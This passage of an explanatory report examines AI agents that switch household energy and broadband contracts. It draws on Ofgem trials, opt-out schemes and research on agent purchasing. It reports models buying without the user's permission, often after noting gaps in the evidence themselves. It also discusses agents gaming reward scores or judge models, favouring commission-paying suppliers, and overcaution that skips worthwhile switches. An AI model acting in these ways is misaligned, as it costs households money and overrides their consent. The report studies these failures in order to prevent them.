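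Requiring customers to approve the switch didn't get them the best price. About half of those who switched in the first trial took the exclusive tariff and saved £261 on average, while those who chose another tariff through energyhelpline saved £352. These were different households, so the £91 gap isn't an exact measure of what the first group missed, but Ofgem acknowledges that the exclusive tariff wasn't the cheapest on the market. Energyhelpline showed customers other deals once they got in touch, and many still took the one named in the letter. The Marlows would probably do much the same if an agent asked them to approve a single tariff, so confirmation is weak protection against steering.

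### Whose name was on the letter

Customers were almost twice as likely to switch when the letters came in their supplier's name as when they came in Ofgem's. The envelope also seems to have made a difference. In the first trial, Ofgem put some of its reminder letters in the supplier's envelopes, and 18.5% of the customers who got them switched, compared with 15.0% of those who got everything from Ofgem. In interviews, people said they were more likely to open a letter from their supplier and were surprised to see the company promoting a rival's deal.

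That surprise is a sensible reason to pay attention, because a supplier that recommends a competitor is acting against its own interest. An agent's maker lacks this credibility if it earns a commission on the switch. Littlechild understands that the suppliers that gained customers in the trial paid energyhelpline's costs, so energyhelpline had a commercial interest too. Ofgem's supervision and the auction limited how far that interest could affect the offer, but a household using a commercial agent may have neither protection.

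### What the silence of the majority can show

In every trial, most people who received the letters didn't switch. Some presumably threw the letters away unopened, while others may have read them and decided to stay. Ofgem counted only switches, so its results can't separate the two groups. The decision rule needs the reply rate, which also includes people who considered the offer and rejected it. That rate must be higher than the switching rate, by an unknown amount.

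Some customers who did not reply were clearly not rejecting the tariff. Ofgem offered every customer the same deal and chose at random whether the letter came from their supplier or from Ofgem. About 12 in every 100 customers would have switched if their supplier had written, but stayed where they were because Ofgem wrote instead.

The second attempt supports the same conclusion. Six months after the first trial, Ofgem wrote again to some of the people who hadn't switched, and 14% of them switched. Only a handful of those interviewed afterwards remembered the earlier letters. If the same rate had held for everyone in the supplier-branded group who hadn't switched, two rounds of letters would have led about 37% of that group to switch. Most of those who switched at the second attempt had probably never made up their minds at the first, though a few may have turned down the first offer and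 accepted a better one, because the savings had changed in the meantime.

Other people cared who the supplier was. When a small or medium company provided the exclusive tariff, only 26% of those who switched chose it, compared with 70% and 68% in the two large trials, where the company was better known. This caution seems reasonable after the supplier failures of 2021.

Littlechild (2021), an economist who was Britain's first electricity regulator, goes further in *Time to stop digging* and argues that staying put is often the right choice. He cites a University of East Anglia study of an earlier collective switch, The Big Switch, which found that people's decisions, including decisions not to switch, were largely rational and that they didn't treat energy from different suppliers as interchangeable. However, people normally have to sign up for a collective switch themselves. Someone who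 has registered, received an offer and declined it has thought about the matter, while Ofgem's customers had done nothing for at least three years. The study is therefore better evidence for respecting the choice of people who decline an offer than for treating people who don't respond as having declined.

The trials also treated silence as consent to data sharing. Suppliers passed on customers' tariff and usage data unless the customers objected, and only 911 of about 254,000 did. Ofgem concludes that customers are happy for suppliers to share their data in this way. They may be, but the figure would be the same if most of them hadn't read the first letter. It would be a mistake to explain ignored offers by inattention without considering the same explanation for ignored privacy notices.

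### The British plan to switch people by default

*Domestic energy retail consultation* (2021), from BEIS, the UK department then responsible for energy, proposed introducing opt-in switching in stages and testing an opt-out version. In the test, households on default tariffs would move to a more competitive tariff unless they refused. The department discussed how people could reverse a switch, what to do about customers in debt, and how to set up payments with a supplier the customer hadn't chosen. It expected neither scheme to start before 2024, because Parliament would have to pass a law first.

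StepChange, a debt charity, welcomed the test, since low-income households are more likely to be on expensive default tariffs. It also asked for minimum service standards, because rising gas prices were already putting small suppliers at risk. Citizens Advice supported opt-in switching, particularly for people who can't easily switch online, but considered opt-out switching far more challenging.

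The consultation closed on 15 October 2021, during the wave of supplier failures. Two months later the energy secretary, Kwarteng, announced in *Wholesale energy prices and future energy retail market policy* that he was pausing work on both schemes. Ministers later changed their aim. The UK government's *Delivering a better energy retail market* (2023) describes high switching rates as one sign of a healthy market, but not as a target in itself. The government wanted customers to be able to stay with a supplier for years if that suited them.

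If an opt-out scheme had been running in early 2021, it might have moved many people, without their asking, to suppliers that collapsed by the end of the year. Those people would have had a much stronger complaint than someone who had chosen such a supplier themselves.

### Littlechild's objections

Littlechild had warned of this danger in February 2021, before most of the failures, citing a finding by the consultancy Cornwall Insight that four in ten of the suppliers offering the cheapest tariffs between 2015 and 2017 later left the market. One supplier that Ofgem's trials had offered to customers was reportedly in financial difficulty at the time and also left. Investment advisers have to check that an investment's risk suits the client, and Littlechild asks why a regulator that recommends an energy supplier shouldn't have to do the same.

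Littlechild also raises the issue of consent and objects that customers want different things. Some prefer a particular way of paying or a supplier they already trust, so a single winning tariff would leave part of the group worse off even if it were cheap. He also notes that nobody seemed to have studied whether people were happy with their new supplier. When Ofgem published the results of the first trial, it was following up participants, mainly to see whether they would switch again once their fixed deal ended.

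The CMA had rejected opt-out switching in 2015, according to Littlechild. It feared that moving many accounts at once would cause delays and mistaken transfers, and that fixing the type of tariff in advance would discourage suppliers from trying anything new. Its worry about mistakes was reasonable, because at the 0.5% error rate that Ofgem estimated in 2016, moving the 10 million customers the CMA considered disengaged would cause about 50,000 mistaken transfers. The CMA later became more favourable to collective switching.

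In autumn 2018, during an Ofgem trial, one supplier sent energyhelpline the wrong usage data for most of its customers who pay a cheaper rate at night, so 19,276 people were due to receive misleading savings figures. Because the trial was opt-in, they still had a chance to notice something odd before agreeing to switch. Under an opt-out scheme, the same mistake could have moved thousands of them to the wrong tariff without their doing anything.

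Some of these objections apply less to a household's own agent. The Marlows have given it permission themselves, and it can follow their preferences instead of choosing one tariff for a whole region. That answers much of what Littlechild says about consent and varied tastes. But the agent can't predict any better than Ofgem which cheap supplier will fail. And if a company's agents all use the same data, they can repeat one mistake across thousands of homes, as a government scheme could.

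Opt-in also limits how many customers can switch at once. During the first trial, so many people called energyhelpline that Ofgem extended the deadline by four days. Littlechild calculates that writing to 10 million customers in groups of 100,000, four times a year, would take 25 years. Most of the early switchers would have rolled back onto a default tariff long before then. Software could handle far more conversations at once, so this is one problem AI agents might solve.

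### American towns that buy electricity for everyone

Opt-out switching already happens in parts of the United States. In Ohio, a town can negotiate an electricity deal for its residents, and each household gets that deal unless it refuses. Littlechild reports that over 90% of households typically stay in.

A town can do this only if a majority of its voters approve it in an election. By 2006, 207 of Ohio's 1,054 communities had done so. Illinois has a similar system, and in California each community's governing body decides, according to Littlechild. A vote gives the scheme some legitimacy, but not each resident's consent, since somebody who voted against it still has to opt out. The Marlows' mandate is stronger in this respect because they wrote it themselves. The town's advantage is that it holds a public debate before deciding, and residents can vote out the people who negotiated a bad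 deal.

The 90% in Ohio and the 22% in Ofgem's first trial both fit a pattern in which most people end up with whatever happens if they do nothing. But the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of defaults alone, because the Ohio residents lived in places that had chosen to take part, while Ofgem wrote to people selected for their inactivity.

### When the default is a bad one

That pattern is more worrying because evidence from Medicare Part D, the American programme that covers prescription drugs mainly for older people, suggests that people often don't object to defaults that are bad for them.

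Private insurers run the plans, and each plan covers a different list of medicines. The government assigns many low-income members to a plan at random if they don't choose one, so chance determines how well their medicines are covered. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton, Vabson and colleagues, 2023) used this random assignment to test whether people with a poor match were more likely to leave. They were hardly more likely to do so, even when staying meant going without a substantial amount of medication. Whether people made an active choice seemed to depend more on passing events in their lives than on how attentive they generally were.

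This weakens the case for notice with veto, because the figures for Offer A assumed that people object only to switches that don't suit them. If objections depend as little on suitability as they do in Medicare, a veto would stop very few bad switches. The effect may be weaker for a family like the Marlows, since drug coverage is much harder to judge than an energy bill, and the people in the study had low incomes and often poor health. An agent also chooses a tariff for a particular household, while Medicare assigns plans at random. But if people keep whatever they are given, the quality of the agent's choice matters far more than the length of the notice period.

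The Medicare results support one part of Ofgem's experience, that writing a second time reached different people. If people's attention varies for reasons unrelated to the offer, asking again later should have this effect.

### Alerts that an investor has to act on

A robo-adviser can also leave every decision with the client. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière studied one that did this for employee savings plans. It proposed a portfolio and sent an alert when the investor's holdings drifted too far from the target, but the investor could ignore the advice. People who signed up paid more attention to their savings and traded more. After alerts, they changed their holdings, which kept them closer to their target.

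These investors had chosen to subscribe, so they were probably more willing to respond than Ofgem's customers. An alert is also easier to act on than an invitation to change supplier, since the investor has already agreed the target and only has to restore it. A switching agent could also agree a target with its users in advance. If the Marlows had already described a good broadband deal, they could approve an offer by checking it against that description instead of considering the whole market again. The study also suggests that being asked can keep people interested in their own affairs, a benefit the decision rule leaves out.

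### How far people would let an AI agent go

None of these experiments involved an AI agent spending somebody's money. Shimizu and colleagues asked people directly how far they would let one go.

The researchers built 270 shopping cases from real reviews of clothes and hotels. Each case described a shopper with a known concern, such as shoes being too narrow, and a product the agent had found. In the most favourable version, the product matched the shopper's taste, the description resolved the concern, the price was normal, and the item was in stock and returnable. The researchers then made one thing worse at a time, for example by removing the information about width or making the sale final. They also combined some of these problems. Fifteen people imagined themselves as the shopper and chose the furthest the agent should go: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

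Even when everything favoured the product, people didn't allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. They refused outright in only four of those, and in the other 33 they wanted the agent to confirm first. So they mostly wanted to see the product before the agent paid, and didn't object to the product itself.

Across the cases, people allowed automatic purchases in half of their judgments about hotels but only a quarter of those about clothes. They agreed most about final sales, which nearly everyone wanted to confirm. An energy contract with a £100 exit fee is somewhat like a final sale, while a savings account with instant access is closer to a returnable pair of shoes. These comparisons fit the defaults suggested earlier for those contracts, although nobody in the study judged a contract.

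### How far the models went

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to sixteen language models. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the results may not hold for the models released this autumn. For each person, the researchers took the cases where that person had not authorised an automatic purchase and counted how often the model bought anyway. The rate ranged from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B.

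The instructions strongly encouraged the models to buy. They said that the user had delegated the purchase, didn't want interruptions, and would consider the task unfinished if the model only made a recommendation. A company that earns a commission on each sale might well write similar instructions, but the figures don't show how the models act without them.

When the user told the models to buy the best match and not check back, they bought in 97% of the fully favourable clothing cases. When the user's standing instruction was to buy only if confident and otherwise ask, they bought in 34% of those cases, and almost never when the product information was missing or contradictory. The cautious instruction brings the overall purchase rate close to the 41% of judgments that allowed automatic purchase, but the agent can't tell from it which favourable cases a particular person would want to see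 before buying.

The models almost never bought anything priced above the user's stated limit, even models that were otherwise reckless. Below the limit, with permissive instructions, they bought about as readily at 90% of the limit as at 12%. A firm number in a mandate therefore works well as a limit, but the Marlows shouldn't expect an agent to become more careful as a contract approaches the longest term they allow.

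More troubling, when models bought despite missing or conflicting information, they had recorded the problem themselves 60% of the time. Better reading of contract terms therefore wouldn't have prevented most of these purchases.

### Giving the model a person's own policy

Shimizu and colleagues next turned each person's answers into a short written policy, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the model's instructions. Unauthorised purchases fell for all sixteen models, by 35 percentage points on average. The table shows five of the models.

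| Model | Bought without permission, no policy | With the person's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The models achieved this partly by asking for confirmation more often, in 32% of cases instead of 4%, which is closer to the 50% that people wanted. They also became more cautious and failed to make 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%.

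This result looks much better than that of Yan's experiment with rules that people wrote themselves, but the two studies tested different things. Yan's participants had to foresee what would matter to them and then resist approving bad requests during the day. Shimizu and colleagues derived each policy from a person's judgments and tested the model on the same cases, so the policy was bound to fit those cases well. Their result shows that models can largely follow a good policy, but it doesn't show that a household would have such a policy.

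### A second model that checks the evidence

The researchers also tested a separate, cheaper model as a check on the agent. Before each purchase, the checker read the product information and judged whether it settled the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. Applied to the agents' earlier decisions, the check stopped every purchase that rested on missing or contradictory information. Relying on the agents' own assessments of the evidence would have stopped only 60% of them.

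At its most permissive setting, the checker led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. That saves people a lot of time, but it does not necessarily mean an agent can safely skip nearly three-quarters of its questions.

The number is less impressive than it looks, because the checker uses only the evidence about the product. It never made the agent ask in the fully favourable cases, even though 59% of judgments about those cases didn't allow an automatic purchase. Some of the 476 questions it saved were therefore questions people wanted to be asked. The researchers also made the missing information obvious in the cases they wrote, whereas a real supplier's website can be vague in subtler ways.

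It would still be a useful minimum standard for contracts. If the Marlows care about upload speed and the broadband page lists only the download speed, the checker should stop the application, however confident the agent is.

### Learning where one person draws the line

People disagreed a lot about the same cases. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed most about price and about products that didn't match the shopper's taste.

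Some of this came from consistent differences between people. A simple program trained on some of a person's answers predicted the rest with a median accuracy of about 72%, compared with 30% to 68% for programs trained on the other people's answers. When the program only had to predict whether the person would allow an automatic purchase, 30 to 40 answers were enough to reach the 79% mentioned earlier. No combination of model and standing instruction did as well, even when the researchers picked the best one for each person.

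Shimizu and colleagues also report that always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time, which makes the 79% less striking. When the best version of the program predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, it was right only about 65% of the time. An agent that relied on it would act without permission in about a third of the purchases it made alone.

The program also has to be retrained for each kind of purchase. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a program trained on clothes or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time on the same category but only about 32% of the time on the other, which is no better than guessing among the three answers. A household that changes its energy contract once a year would take decades to give 30 real answers. Its agent would have to ask about invented offers instead, and people may be more relaxed about those than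 about real contracts.

The fifteen people judged invented purchases while playing the role of someone else. Most came from the researchers' circle, and two, who supplied 30% of the judgments, are among the paper's authors. Leaving those two out changes little, since participants still withheld automatic purchase in 25 of the remaining 45 judgments on the favourable cases. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from people changing their minds.

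### Wanting to be asked, and not answering

Most people in that study wanted the agent to ask, but most people in Ofgem's trials didn't take up an offer when asked. Both can be true of the same household, because people want a say in what happens to their money but are also busy.

When people must confirm a switch, those who don't reply miss out on any savings. Suppose 100 households could each save £298 a year, the average in Ofgem's first trial. If 22.4% accept when asked, the group saves about £6,700. If 90% stay in a default switch, as in Ohio, the group saves about £26,800. The extra £20,100 comes from about 68 households that never said yes. If each unsuitable switch loses £80, as in the earlier energy example, switching those households saves money on average as long as the switch suits more than 21% of them.

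The financial case for switching without waiting for people to confirm is strong, at least for energy. But the calculation, like the decision rule, ignores people's wish to decide for themselves. Some people withheld permission even in the most favourable cases, and a bigger saving might not have changed their minds.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in what happens when the user doesn't reply. Not buying a pair of shoes costs the user nothing, but not switching an energy contract leaves them with a higher bill. Shimizu and colleagues asked people whether the agent should check with them, but not what it should do if they didn't reply. Someone could reasonably want the agent to ask first but go ahead if they forget to answer.

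Under the Marlows' mandate, the agent switches their energy contract unless they object, but switches their broadband only if they approve. Nobody has tested how well such instructions work. A good trial would take households that had already allowed an agent to look for deals and randomly assign whether the agent waited for approval or switched unless they objected. Some months later, researchers would phone those who had not responded, tell them what had happened to their contract, and ask whether they were glad.

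## Training an agent to serve the user's interest

Shimizu and colleagues reduced how often sixteen models acted without permission by adding a written policy to the models' instructions. A developer can also change the model itself, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. The scoring method matters because the model learns whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the developer never intended.

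### Scoring a choice by regret

Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *E-GenRM* (2026), a paper on training shopping agents, explains that shopping has no such check, because the right product depends on what the shopper wants and on many kinds of evidence about the products. Energy choices are easier to check, because ordinary code can find the cheapest tariff from a household's meter readings and a list of the tariffs on sale.

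A developer could build the training cases from old records. Each case starts on a past date, and the agent gets the household's contract, its meter readings up to that day and the tariffs then available. The scoring program also has the following year's readings, so it can calculate what each option would have cost. The agent's score is minus its regret, so it gets zero for the best option the mandate allows and −30 for one that would have cost the household £30 more.

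The records need to cover many years. A mild winter favours the same tariffs in every home, so an agent trained on one year could learn to choose those tariffs whatever the weather. If the records stopped in 2020, they would leave out the supplier failures of 2021, and the agent would learn that the cheapest supplier is always safe. Including 2021 creates another problem, because a language model may have been trained on news reports about those failures. The developer should therefore give the suppliers invented names, so that the agent can't recognise the ones that failed.

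Regret also gives the model more to learn from than a pass-or-fail score. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) explains that a common training method compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average across several attempts. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. With pass-or-fail scores, this often happens on hard tasks because every attempt fails. With regret, an attempt that picks the tenth-cheapest tariff still scores better than one that picks the twentieth.

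The score has to treat the mandate differently from price. *ShopSimulator* (2026) compares two ways to reward a shopping agent for a customer with several requirements. The looser score averages across the requirements, as long as the product is the right type, while the stricter one cuts the reward sharply if the product misses any of them. Under the looser score, a broadband contract that met four of the Marlows' five requirements but exceeded their 18-month limit by running for 24 months would earn 80% of the reward. The Marlows wouldn't trade that limit for a faster router, so the stricter score suits a mandate better.

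### How similar scores go wrong

Calculating regret requires a full list of tariffs and a year of readings, so a company may prefer a score that is easier to collect. Suppose the £50 exit fee on the Marlows' contract lapses in 60 days, and Offer A will still be on sale then. The table compares three ways of scoring what the agent does today. The last two count only what it has achieved by the end of the day, and the saving is calculated without subtracting the exit fee.

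| What the agent does | Minus regret over 12 months | Saving on the yearly price | Completed switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 60 days, then takes Offer A | £0 | £0 | 0 |
| Takes Offer A today | −£33.27 | £101.75 | 1 |
| Takes Offer B today | −£45.02 | £90.00 | 1 |
| Never switches | −£85.02 | £0 | 0 |

Waiting is best for the family, but both of the easier scores reward switching today. That switch would also break the mandate, because it would save less than £60.

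The developer could fix the savings score by counting the exit fee and letting each case run for a full year. Savings and regret would then rank the options identically, because the old contract costs the same whatever the agent does. But the savings score fails again if an agent manages a household's contracts for several years and is rewarded for each switch. Suppose it moves the Marlows to a deal that costs £915 in the first year and £1,100 a year after that. On the day the price rises, it moves them to Offer A. It scores £107.50 for the first switch and £179.25 for the second, a total of £286.75. Going straight to Offer A and staying there at the same price would score only £101.75, although the family would pay only £5.75 more over the two years. The total is inflated because the score includes the saving from leaving the higher price but doesn't subtract the price rise that made that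 saving possible.

Some developers already train agents on completed sales. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a method that selects real shopping sessions that ended in a purchase and uses the purchased item as the reward signal. The paper treats a purchase as reliable evidence that the agent met the customer's needs. That is a fair assumption when people choose freely from a good list, but a poor one when the agent has talked them into the purchase, as the chatbots did in the book experiment.

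Completed sales would be a worse reward for a switching agent than for a shopping agent that only recommends products. The shopping agent can't buy anything itself, but a switching agent can earn the reward by sending the application without permission. Discarding the sessions without a purchase would also remove every case in which the household was right not to switch.

User ratings have a different weakness, because people can rate only what they see. Suppose one agent writes, "Good news! I've cut your bill by £90 a year and found you a friendly supplier." Another writes that it is keeping the current contract for 60 days because of an exit fee, and that it couldn't check one supplier. The first message would probably get the better rating, even though that agent chose Offer B at the wrong time. Developers can still use ratings to learn whether people understood a message or found it annoying,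 but they shouldn't use them to train the agent's choice of contract.

A price formula can't measure everything that matters in a broadband or insurance contract. Researchers working on shopping agents face a similar problem and use models to judge other models. *Shopping Companion* (2026) uses a judge model to score whether a recommended product fits the customer's request and preferences, and separately rewards the agent for using its search tools correctly. *E-GenRM* trains its judge in three stages, one of which checks the judge's factual claims about a product against the evidence available to it. A similar judge could check whether a home insurance policy covers what the family asked for. But Li and Shi warn that an agent can learn to get high scores from a judge without doing the task well, so developers should use ordinary code wherever it can do the check.

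### Keeping commissions out of the choice

An agent can be good at comparing tariffs and still favour a supplier that pays. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover this problem. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, but buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. Telling the model to be loyal isn't a reliable solution, because it made GPT-5.1 less loyal in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment.

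The simplest remedy is to hide the commissions from the agent. This is worth doing, but it can fail because other information reveals much the same thing. Suppose a company trains its agent on the past choices of human brokers who were paid more for selling Offer B. The agent never sees a commission, but it learns that the brokers usually chose the supplier behind Offer B, so it recommends that supplier by name. Replacing the names in the training data would help, but not if the company had already removed every supplier that doesn't pay commissions. The agent could then pick the best offer for the user only from a biased list.

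The alternative is to show the agent pairs of cases that differ only in the commissions, and penalise it for changing its choice. Suppose Offer A pays a £10 commission and Offer B pays £40 in the first version, and the commissions are swapped in the second. The agent picks B 60% of the time in the first version and 10% of the time in the second. B costs the family £11.75 more, so the average regret over the two versions is £4.11. The developer adds a penalty of £20 multiplied by the change in probability. The change here is 50 percentage points, so the penalty is £10.

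| Agent | Picks B when B pays more | Picks B when A pays more | Average regret | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced by commission | 60% | 10% | £4.11 | £10.00 | £14.11 |
| Always picks B | 100% | 100% | £11.75 | £0 | £11.75 |
| Always picks A | 0% | 0% | £0 | £0 | £0 |

These figures are worked examples, not results from a trained agent. They show why the penalty can't replace regret. An agent that always picks B ignores commissions but still gives bad advice, and only the regret term distinguishes it from one that always picks A. A large penalty can even make the agent worse for a while, because the agent can also narrow the gap by picking B more often in the second version.

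The commissions in a pair have to be far enough apart to change a biased agent's choice. Under the scoring formula described earlier, an agent with a weight of 0.2 on commission would choose Offer A in both versions, so it would receive no penalty despite its bias. The developer would need a gap of more than £58.75 between the commissions to make that agent switch to B. If the offers were £3 apart in value, a gap of just over £15 would be enough. Training should therefore include some large commissions and many pairs of offers that are nearly equal in value.

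Changing only the commission amounts could miss bias like that in the flight experiment, which didn't consistently depend on the commission's size. Some pairs should instead change which supplier the company's instructions describe as a partner. The developer also has to run the whole service on each version, including the search for offers and the questions to the user. If it changes only the final prompt, both versions will contain the same biased list of offers.

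Commissions should change the agent's choice only if the company passes them on to the family, in which case the scoring program should subtract them from the price. The family also needs to know what the company earns. Ordinary code can add that to the message after the agent has chosen, so the family can see the commissions even if the agent can't. A developer can keep some pairs out of training and use them to test the finished agent.

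### Training the choice to act, ask or leave

A developer can use old tariffs to train an agent to find the cheapest contract, but tariffs don't show whether a household would have wanted to be asked before a switch. To train for that, the developer needs people's own judgments, such as those Shimizu and colleagues collected. The developer can then score the agent against each judgment for overreach, which is doing more without asking than the user would allow, and overcaution, which is doing less.

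The penalties shouldn't be equal, because the mistakes don't do equal harm. In the earlier table, a bad broadband switch costs the Marlows £200 and missing a good one costs them £60. If the training penalties match those amounts, the agent's best policy when it can't ask is to switch only if it is more than 77% sure the switch is good. With equal penalties, it would switch whenever it was more than 50% sure.

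*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested how such penalties affect whether a model answers a question or admits that it doesn't know. On one hard logic puzzle about which of five people are lying, a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers was right in 40.6% of its attempts and wrong in 48.4%. With a penalty of five, it declined every time. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, a penalty of five makes answering worthwhile only above 83% confidence, so declining was the sensible choice.

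When the researchers trained one model on various penalties and stated the current one in its prompt, changing the stated penalty affected the model's behaviour much less than training a separate model for each penalty did. So a company with many customers probably can't make one agent suitably cautious for every household just by writing "be very careful with broadband" in its instructions. It would be safer for the agent to report its confidence and for ordinary code to apply the threshold for each contract.

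That works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. When it states 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. A developer can encourage this with a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a good switch as 1 and a bad one as 0. If an agent that is right 80% of the time states 80% confidence, its average penalty is 0.16. If it states 99%, the average rises to about 0.196, so it does best by stating its true confidence.

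The earlier pension example showed how expensive overconfidence can be. To check the agent's accuracy, the developer needs to find out which switches users were glad of, including users who never answered its messages. An agent trained only on users who reply would be accurate for them but not necessarily for everyone else.

Developers can also use simulation to train an agent to ask the user. *The Oversight Game* (2025) trained one language model to choose between acting and asking, while another played the human and chose whether to trust or oversee it. Simulated people are much easier to consult than real ones, but the developer would have to make most of them ignore the agent's message to match the households in Ofgem's trials.

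### Penalising forbidden steps

Ordinary code can easily detect some overreach, such as an agent sending a broadband application before anyone approved it or signing a 24-month energy contract. Li and Shi tested a way to train agents not to take such steps. They were interested in agents that phone banks and resolve billing disputes. These agents can break rules and still get the right result. Li works for Pine AI, whose business is agents of this kind.

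One training method gives the agent its usual reward for finishing the task but subtracts points as soon as it takes a forbidden step. It also awards a few points for the correct alternative, such as checking a required condition before acting. On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained only on the outcome learned to do the work but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the added penalties almost never broke them and finished about as many tasks.

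A harder test used real computer commands, some of which could destroy files or databases. Agents trained only on the outcome took 3.71 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 0.66 for agents trained with penalties. The agents trained with penalties also took about three times as many useful actions, so they weren't safer because they did less. But these were small models that completed only around a tenth of the tasks, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the method still needs testing on a highly capable model.

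Agents trained with the penalties but without any reward for finishing stopped completing tasks altogether, because doing nothing breaks no rules. Similarly, a switching company that penalised every unauthorised switch but ignored missed savings could end up with an agent that leaves every family on its default tariff.

Li and Shi advise developers to penalise particular actions and never a lack of progress. Overcaution is often a failure to act, so this advice affects how to handle it. The developer could leave the missed saving in the main score, where it already counts as regret, and separately penalise each needless question, since code can detect when the agent sends one. With a penalty of £2 a question, the agent would have a reason to ask about broadband but not to ask the Marlows four times about the same tariff. The agent should earn points for asking only when the mandate requires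 approval, or it could collect them by asking constantly.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a broader framework in which an agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting includes preparing a draft that the user can reject, as the Marlows' agent does when it fills in a broadband application without sending it. The framework subtracts separate penalties from the agent's score for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy. It treats permission as a firm limit rather than another penalty, so an agent that doesn't know whether it has permission can still ask but can't take any outside action.

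None of these projects trained an agent to switch household contracts. The shopping agents learned to find products, and Li and Shi used substitutes for live phone calls because experiments on real customers would be slow and hard to repeat. The separate methods look promising, but it is not yet known whether they work together on contracts.

### Proposals for loyal agents

Lawyers and consumer groups have asked what an agent's maker should owe its users. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop or run consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health. It points out that these companies have no standard way to disclose conflicts of interest and are not required to disclose them.

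The American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports wants developers to build loyalty into the agent. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes an agent that would resist hidden kickbacks and act in ways its user could expect and understand. The nonprofit's separate standard for AI in consumer finance would make the customer's financial interests the product's primary objective and let customers override what the product does. The standard sets a goal for training but leaves the method to developers.

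Consumer Reports also works with Stanford researchers on a project called Loyal Agents. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa sent people to the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes plans to test loyalty in simulations judged by a language model, and to develop a form of delegated authority that users can withdraw.

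The project has already produced a test, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), which presents a legal framework for evaluating an agent's loyalty, along with a dataset and results. This goes further than a statement of principles, but it evaluates agents and doesn't train them. A developer could use such a test as a training score, but would then need new cases to check whether the agent had become loyal or had only learned the test.

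### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Most companies that offer switching agents will probably build them on someone else's model, so the model developer's rules matter. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation, and says that models need to understand what people intend and value so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

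The company that runs a switching agent and the customer who uses it may want different things. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The switching company is the developer here, so its instructions normally outrank the Marlows', even if it also earns the commission.

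OpenAI has made stronger promises about its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published that March, commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI also promises never to use its own instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October changes left the principles containing this promise unchanged. But the promise doesn't cover instructions that a switching company writes for its own service, which fall under OpenAI's usage policies.

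In a passage of the October Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also says that a model can help people reflect on a choice but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. So an agent that is 95% sure the Marlows would accept a broadband deal still doesn't have their permission. It can use notice with veto for their energy because they agreed to that in their mandate.

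Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants for its Claude models, deals more directly with businesses whose interests conflict with their customers'. Businesses may restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally assume they have a legitimate reason, but they must not turn it against its users, for example by having it deceive them or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. On my reading, a switching company could tell Claude to search only its partner suppliers, but couldn't tell it to conceal a cheaper tariff it had found. Claude should also be willing to say what it can't help with, so it could tell the Marlows that it can't check the other suppliers.

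The constitution covers bargaining too. If Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. An agent haggling over the Marlows' broadband could therefore decline to reveal the most they would pay, but it couldn't invent a rival offer.

Both companies also worry about overcaution. The constitution lists unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks among the ways Claude can be unhelpful. OpenAI's March post advises models to prefer reversible actions and avoid bad surprises, while still finishing the job quickly. Neither document gives a figure for how sure an agent should be before it signs a contract, so a switching company would have to set that threshold itself.

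Written principles can guide training, but they don't guarantee the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The March post gives several explanations, including that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, if the supplier of Offer A was usually the cheapest in training, an agent might learn to choose that supplier and keep choosing it after it raises its prices.

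## Auditing a switching agent in use

A developer may train an agent well and still not know how it will treat customers a year later. By then the company running the agent may have changed its instructions, signed new deals with suppliers or replaced the model. Someone therefore has to examine the switches the agent makes for real households.

### The steps and the records they need

The first three steps in the table use records the company should already have. The next two produce new evidence, and the last continues as long as the agent is in use.

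| Step | Records or access the auditor needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
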